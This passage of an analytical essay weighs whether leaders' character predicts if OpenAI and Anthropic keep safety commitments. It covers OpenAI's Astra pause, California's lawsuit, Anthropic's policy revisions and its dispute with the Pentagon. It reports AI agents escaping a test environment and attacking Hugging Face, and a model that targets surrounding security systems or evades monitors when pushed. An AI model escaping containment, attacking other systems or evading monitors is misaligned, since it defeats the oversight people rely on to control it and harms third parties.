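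Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. It also said that the large run had restarted on 28 August, four days before this confirmation. So OpenAI did hold back a major training run, but the rating was not the only reason. It released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. These are OpenAI's own accounts of what it gave up. But a company that wanted to ignore its framework could have taken longer to decide that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI told the public the day after it reached that conclusion.

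Not For Private Gain cited the partial pause as a sign that the framework was still in effect, but criticised OpenAI for failing to update it, which OpenAI had said it would do before any model reached the Critical level. As a result, OpenAI had to work out the safeguards while it was already developing the model that needed them. It is also unclear whether a partial pause was enough. According to the group's summary, the framework calls for OpenAI to stop development once it judges that a model has reached the Critical level, but some Astra training was still going on under the new security rules on 18 August.

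OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level at that point, and that it had adequate safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. That may be a fair reading of the rule. Under that reading, though, OpenAI can affect when the duty to stop begins, because it decides when to confirm a rating.

The release decision was also a close call. OpenAI reported that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the July incident, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers push it to.

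OpenAI probably kept its promise to add safeguards during development, but it's less clear whether it kept the rule on stopping. Its announcements about Astra don't mention the clause on competitors, so it doesn't seem to have relied on that clause to relax anything. They also don't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee insisted on the slowdown, approved it or only heard about it.

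### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the office sued the Foundation and the company.

In the incident, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from the models and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

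Some of OpenAI's disclosures support the state. Not For Private Gain cites the company's technical report, which says staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company also acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

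Whether the July failure broke a promise depends on what OpenAI had said about monitoring. If it told the public that it constantly supervised experiments like these, that statement was false. If it said only that monitoring was important and that it monitored its riskiest work, the failure was serious but may not have broken a promise. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a more direct allegation about honesty. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

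OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson called the company's response to the Hugging Face hack "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

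California brought its claims under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so it could have sued OpenAI without the 2025 agreement. The agreement may still have made it easier for Bonta's office to follow what OpenAI was doing.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misled user. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a penalty of either size. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to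 protect.

### Whether a kept promise counts against character

Suppose OpenAI did follow its framework when it slowed work on Astra. Altman was in charge, and several former colleagues had testified that spring that they didn't trust him. A company with a distrusted leader would then have kept a promise even though it meant slowing its own work, which seems to count against the idea that a leader's character predicts what the company will do.

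How much a kept promise counts as evidence that a leader's character is irrelevant depends on how likely the company was to keep it anyway. In an invented example, a company with a distrusted leader has a 25% chance of keeping a particular promise if character matters and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Someone who initially thinks the two views equally likely should, after seeing the company keep the promise, think it 67% likely that character is irrelevant. But if outside pressure raises the two chances to 90% and 95%, the same observation should raise that person's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

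The second set of numbers is closer to OpenAI's situation in August 2026. Its agents had just attacked another company, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. That gave it a reason to release Astra quickly, but another scandal could have ruined the sale. The penalty P in the inequality K < P + W was unusually high, so almost any chief executive would have slowed down.

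The delays Kolter described are better evidence about character, because the public didn't know about them at the time. If he is right that nobody pushed back, that counts modestly in favour of Altman and his colleagues, though they might have behaved differently if the committee had lacked the power to insist.

The break-in itself is weak evidence about Altman. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Similar failures at companies with very different leaders suggest that the technology and the pace of work contributed. The allegation about undisclosed incidents is more relevant. The suit doesn't name Altman as a defendant, and OpenAI may have had reasons to leave some incidents out, such as unfinished investigations. But if California proves that OpenAI knowingly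 misled the public, that would closely resemble what the directors accused Altman of doing to them in 2023.

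## Anthropic's promise to pause training, and its removal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind them, and in February 2026 it withdrew that promise. Amodei was chief executive throughout, and he and his colleagues had a reputation for taking safety seriously. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the decision about as harshly as he had criticized Altman, but he didn't read it as a sign that the company had stopped caring about safety.

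In 2023, Amodei's public record gave little cause for concern. He had left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded a public benefit corporation that advertised its caution. But Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. That assurance didn't hold, since Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier by 2026. The evidence for the promise is mostly private, so outsiders can't check how firmly anyone made it.

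### What the promise required

The RSP consisted of if-then rules. If a model could do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and ASL-3 to models one step more dangerous. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

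Anthropic backed these rules with a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for them. For example, if tests showed that a model in training could explain how to make a pathogen, and the filters for questions about pathogens weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

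In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause on rivals, added in 2025, is similar.

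Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce any of this. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees of the LTBT, and employees can report violations, but the main deterrent was embarrassment. Relying on embarrassment was intentional, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They thought a company that had publicly tied safety to a standard would work hard to meet it.

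### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers every revision up to July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Looser rules on how to test models; six months allowed between full evaluations instead of three |
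| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause removed; Risk Reports and Safety Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
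| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees see the full Risk Reports |

Anthropic also admitted breaking some of its rules in small ways. In an October 2024 disclosure that is still on its page of policy updates, it said it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and hadn't designed one set of tests to show the required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders would probably never have found out if Anthropic hadn't told them.

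The timing of the two changes in the spring of 2025 makes them look worse. In 2023 a sceptic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear. One of his reasons, which Mowshowitz quotes, was Anthropic's promise that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would work out what would halt scaling after ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that promise on 31 March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

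The other change concerned theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. ASL-3 security protects them because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against any sophisticated insider. It argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than from theft.

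That may be right. But Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting the weights from sophisticated technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. So Anthropic would probably have had to delay Opus 4 under the stricter reading. It ruled out that reading the week before launch.

### What replaced the pause

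Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment" not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) instead has one list of the company's own plans and another of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

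Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't have them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. For example, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

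An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still hold back because of what competitors are doing. These conditions depend on the term "highly capable", which in version 3.4 means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
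- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a delay when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless, which is both the most likely situation and the one people worry about most. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find. In April 2026, in what it described as a clarification, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it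 is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

The Risk Reports are a more substantial replacement. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from its released models, and from any unreleased ones that pose significantly more risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims. In one, Anthropic frankly claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has pervasive bad goals that nobody has detected.

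Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trustees must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals would create the danger anyway. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

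The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself, and the company has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching that goal when it set it. By April, it had also met a goal to launch some ambitious security projects, which required only starting them.

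### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the promise. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

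Anthropic argued that if it stopped training and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected that it couldn't keep it. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

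Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and he has a large indirect stake in its success through his wife, Daniela Amodei. He says his main reason was that the policy had design flaws, not that danger was rising or that regulation had disappointed him. Company leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone on unclear evidence, the pause would look like a false alarm.

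He also thought the rule was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger enormously expensive safeguards or a halt, so staff had a reason not to declare it. When the evidence is ambiguous, even honest people look much harder for flaws in the evidence for a conclusion that would stop the company.

Some evidence supports this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. On 10 November, after the promise to pause had been removed, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the remaining threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from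 Lagging Indicators*, explains that the decision relied on what Anthropic expected of future models, and that the company didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold by itself.

A company that had to pause if it crossed the line would probably have waited for firmer evidence before saying so, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose anything that might matter to investors, so Anthropic might have been just as candid in the filing under the old policy.

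Even if Karnofsky is right about the distortion, Anthropic could have fixed it without removing the pause, by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's colleagues could fairly answer that no established organisation does this work, but a large contract from Anthropic would have helped to create one.

Williams and Freund make a different objection. They argue that if no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for laws that hold every company back. Amodei did call for a slowdown that autumn, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

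### Whether it had ever been a commitment

In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can "simply change the commitment any time". He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says only Karnofsky had always described it to him as something looser.

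Hubinger replied that his 2023 comment was about what the text required, and that he had never said the text couldn't change. That is literally correct, but the comment was answering a sceptic who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and someone reading it would have concluded that it would.

Others at the company conceded more. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but notes that the policy always allowed for revision. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the first version and much of what staff said about it in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. He also agreed that the RSP had helped recruit people who worried about safety. Anthropic had therefore already received part of the benefit of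 the promise before withdrawing it.

Karnofsky was surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised what, or which decisions had depended on those promises. His challenge is reasonable, but private reassurances to recruits don't usually leave records.

The two sides also disagree about whether anger is useful. Karnofsky regrets that people treated the RSP as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable, because this makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that only the threat of such anger enforced the policy. I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument in the narrow sense that matters for a forecast, because outsiders' anger was nearly all of P in the inequality K < P + W.

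The critics mostly didn't want Anthropic to keep the old rule. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold Anthropic to account for having made it. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came round to it, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would drop when it mattered. They still worried that the company would now release models with unacceptable risks, that other developers would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They suggested promises Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

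On the available evidence, Anthropic amended the promise rather than breaking it. It published the change on the day it took effect, it keeps the old versions on its website, and by its own assessment no model had yet triggered a pause. By contrast, Altman presented the easier version of OpenAI's computing pledge as the original. However, if Anthropic employees privately told people that the company could not back out of its promise, what they said was false.

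The timing also counts against Anthropic. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later the company issued version 2.2 with the old commitment still at the top, and the public learned of the change only in February 2026. The early discussion didn't commit Anthropic to the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. Still, people who chose jobs or argued over legislation during those 13 months were relying on a promise that was already in doubt inside the company.

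### What Anthropic gave up anyway

Anthropic followed the RSP when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that Opus 4 was safe without the stronger protections, so it applied them even though it had no proof that the danger was real. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that the work involved many departments, annoyed some customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and would not have gone as far without something like the RSP. He isn't sure it was worth the effort. Anthropic itself describes the costs as reasonable, so keeping this promise didn't require a large sacrifice. It had also relaxed the security half of the standard a week earlier.

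The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was probably more expensive. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. But in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards.

The RSP had no threshold for hacking, so it was not the reason Anthropic's leaders held the model back. No published rule required them to, which makes their decision better evidence of their character than compliance would have been. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

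On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

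The pause is close to what the 2023 promise called for, except that Amodei chose when it began and will decide when it ends. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic could lose a lot by pausing. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have minded. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to count. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

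## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new policy took effect without the promise to pause training, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). They discussed a different promise. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to. Hegseth threatened to blacklist the company unless it dropped both restrictions.

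Anthropic kept them. Its leaders thus dropped one safety commitment and kept another within a few days, which helps show what character can and can't explain.

### The restrictions and the demand

The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's, allowing offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always contained the two prohibitions. The department didn't treat the prohibitions as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

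The prohibitions were only written terms, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or technically block a forbidden use. The case can therefore show that Anthropic insisted on its terms, but not that the military followed them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform run by the department. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two.

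Amodei explained his objections in a long series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. He made similar points publicly in a January essay that called for "bright red lines". The essay is part of his track record because he published it before the ultimatum. But negotiations had already begun, so he may have written some of it with the department in mind.

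### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

At the February meeting Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He would also stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

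Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department completed the paperwork on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.

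On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as a sign that the department didn't really fear sabotage. The email also makes it less certain that Anthropic flatly refused the department's terms. Michael was responding to a draft from Anthropic, and Lin's order doesn't describe what the draft said, so it isn't clear whether the department was giving way or Anthropic was about to soften its restrictions.

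### What the refusal cost

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the blacklisting. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

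The agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Hegseth's measures threatened Anthropic with a loss in 2026 of at least 20 times a year's income from the agreement. He was trying to raise K, the cost of keeping a promise in the inequality K < P + W, until Anthropic gave in.

The billions in losses were a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to forecast high because it needed to show the court that it faced serious harm. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says it has already lost billions, but the figure in Lin's order covers only the losses expected if the measures took full effect. She blocked them on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. The government's lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had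 kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came while her injunction was protecting the company.

### The department's case against limits set by a supplier

The department argued that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how to fight within the law. A company that forbids some lawful uses of its AI makes part of that decision itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Amodei cannot easily dismiss this argument, because he had told CBS a few months earlier that no one had elected him.

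As a practical example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to phone a supplier in the middle of an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. But Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

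These are good reasons to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but much weaker reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The department's argument also depends on the law being adequate. If Amodei is right that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI, then "all lawful uses" includes some that legislators never considered. Congress could fix that for every supplier, which would be better than relying on one company's terms of service.

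The department's other argument was about sabotage. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the department tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it.

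The remaining issue was trust. The government said it could not rely on Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Mayer and colleagues define a trusted party's integrity as keeping to principles that the person relying on it finds acceptable, and Hegseth plainly didn't accept Anthropic's. A company can therefore lose one party's trust by keeping a promise that others rely on.

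### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. Anthropic had bargained stubbornly but stated its terms openly, which is not sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

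The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the government on the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Defense News reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations and rejected the claim of retaliation.

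The judges disagreed partly about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. She noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, that the private negotiations had stayed respectful, and that Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric in his announcement. The D.C. Circuit judges, in the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal itself. The refusal and the public criticism came within days of each other, often in the same statements, so their effects are hard to separate. The difference matters for other companies because free-speech law offers less help to one that refuses quietly, though Lin's reading of the statute would protect it too.

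Neither dispute is over. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The second designation still stood after Lin's August decision, so Michael could say a week later that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

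On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court hadn't decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems.

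### OpenAI's deal with the same department

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the department. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the department also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer".

Amodei attacked the deal that day in a staff memo that The Information later published. He called the safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department were saying "just straight up lies". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his word alone doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone.

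The safety layer's function matters more than what Amodei called it. A clause that forbids only illegal surveillance adds nothing to a contract that already limits the department to lawful uses. But if the layer is software that stops the model from carrying out certain requests, it could protect people better than Anthropic's restrictions, which depended entirely on the department following them.

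The two companies had different leaders and faced the same demand in the same week, but their circumstances differed too much for the comparison to work as an experiment. OpenAI had a new contract to win and no existing restriction to defend, and by the time it announced its deal, everyone had seen what happened to a company that refused. OpenAI's staff were also divided over the department's position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in March in a personal capacity.

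### Why this promise held

The leaders' convictions best explain the refusal. Amodei and his colleagues had heard the threats two days earlier, and no court had yet helped them. Anthropic maintained that dropping the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Under Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic could have avoided blacklisting by signing, although Lin read the government's later filings as conceding that it would have been blacklisted anyway.

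But under the same leaders, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because it thought competitors would carry on regardless. The same reasoning applied to the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers would accept them, and OpenAI soon made a deal. Anthropic refused anyway. The most likely reason for the difference is that its leaders still believed in the two restrictions but no longer believed in the pause rule, which Karnofsky thought was badly designed. A leader's integrity seems to be a better guide to whether a promise will be kept when the leader still agrees with it, so a forecaster should ask about that agreement as well as about honesty.

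The wording of the restrictions helped too. The restrictions named two uses, and anyone could have seen if Anthropic had dropped either restriction, whereas outsiders struggled to tell when a model had crossed one of the thresholds in the RSP. Anthropic could also keep its promise by declining to sign the new terms. But the contract didn't force it to refuse. The department wanted the restrictions removed, so nobody could have sued Anthropic for giving in. A clear public rule isn't enough by itself either, as Google showed when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

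There is less evidence that Anthropic refused because employees and customers approved. According to a declaration that Lin quotes, the customers who contacted the company expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies filed a brief warning that the blacklisting would discourage debate about the technology's risks, but only after the refusal. Anthropic had recruited many people who worry about safety, and its leaders may well have expected resignations if they gave in. Those expected resignations would have been part of P, the penalty for dropping the promise, though nobody has measured how large it was.

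Access to a court probably did more to reduce what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing than to cause the refusal. Anthropic sued 11 days after refusing, and its leaders may have expected to win, which would have lowered the cost they expected. In an invented example, if the full measures would cost $3 billion and they saw a 70% chance that a judge would block them, the expected cost would be $900 million. Anthropic faced the full set of measures for less than four weeks. It has kept its restrictions since losing in Washington, but Lin's rulings still protect much of the business that Hegseth threatened, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the restrictions for years without those rulings.

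Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the Washington ruling, if it stands, exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, but the ruling does make it riskier for a supplier to promise limits on military use and keep them.

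## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting control

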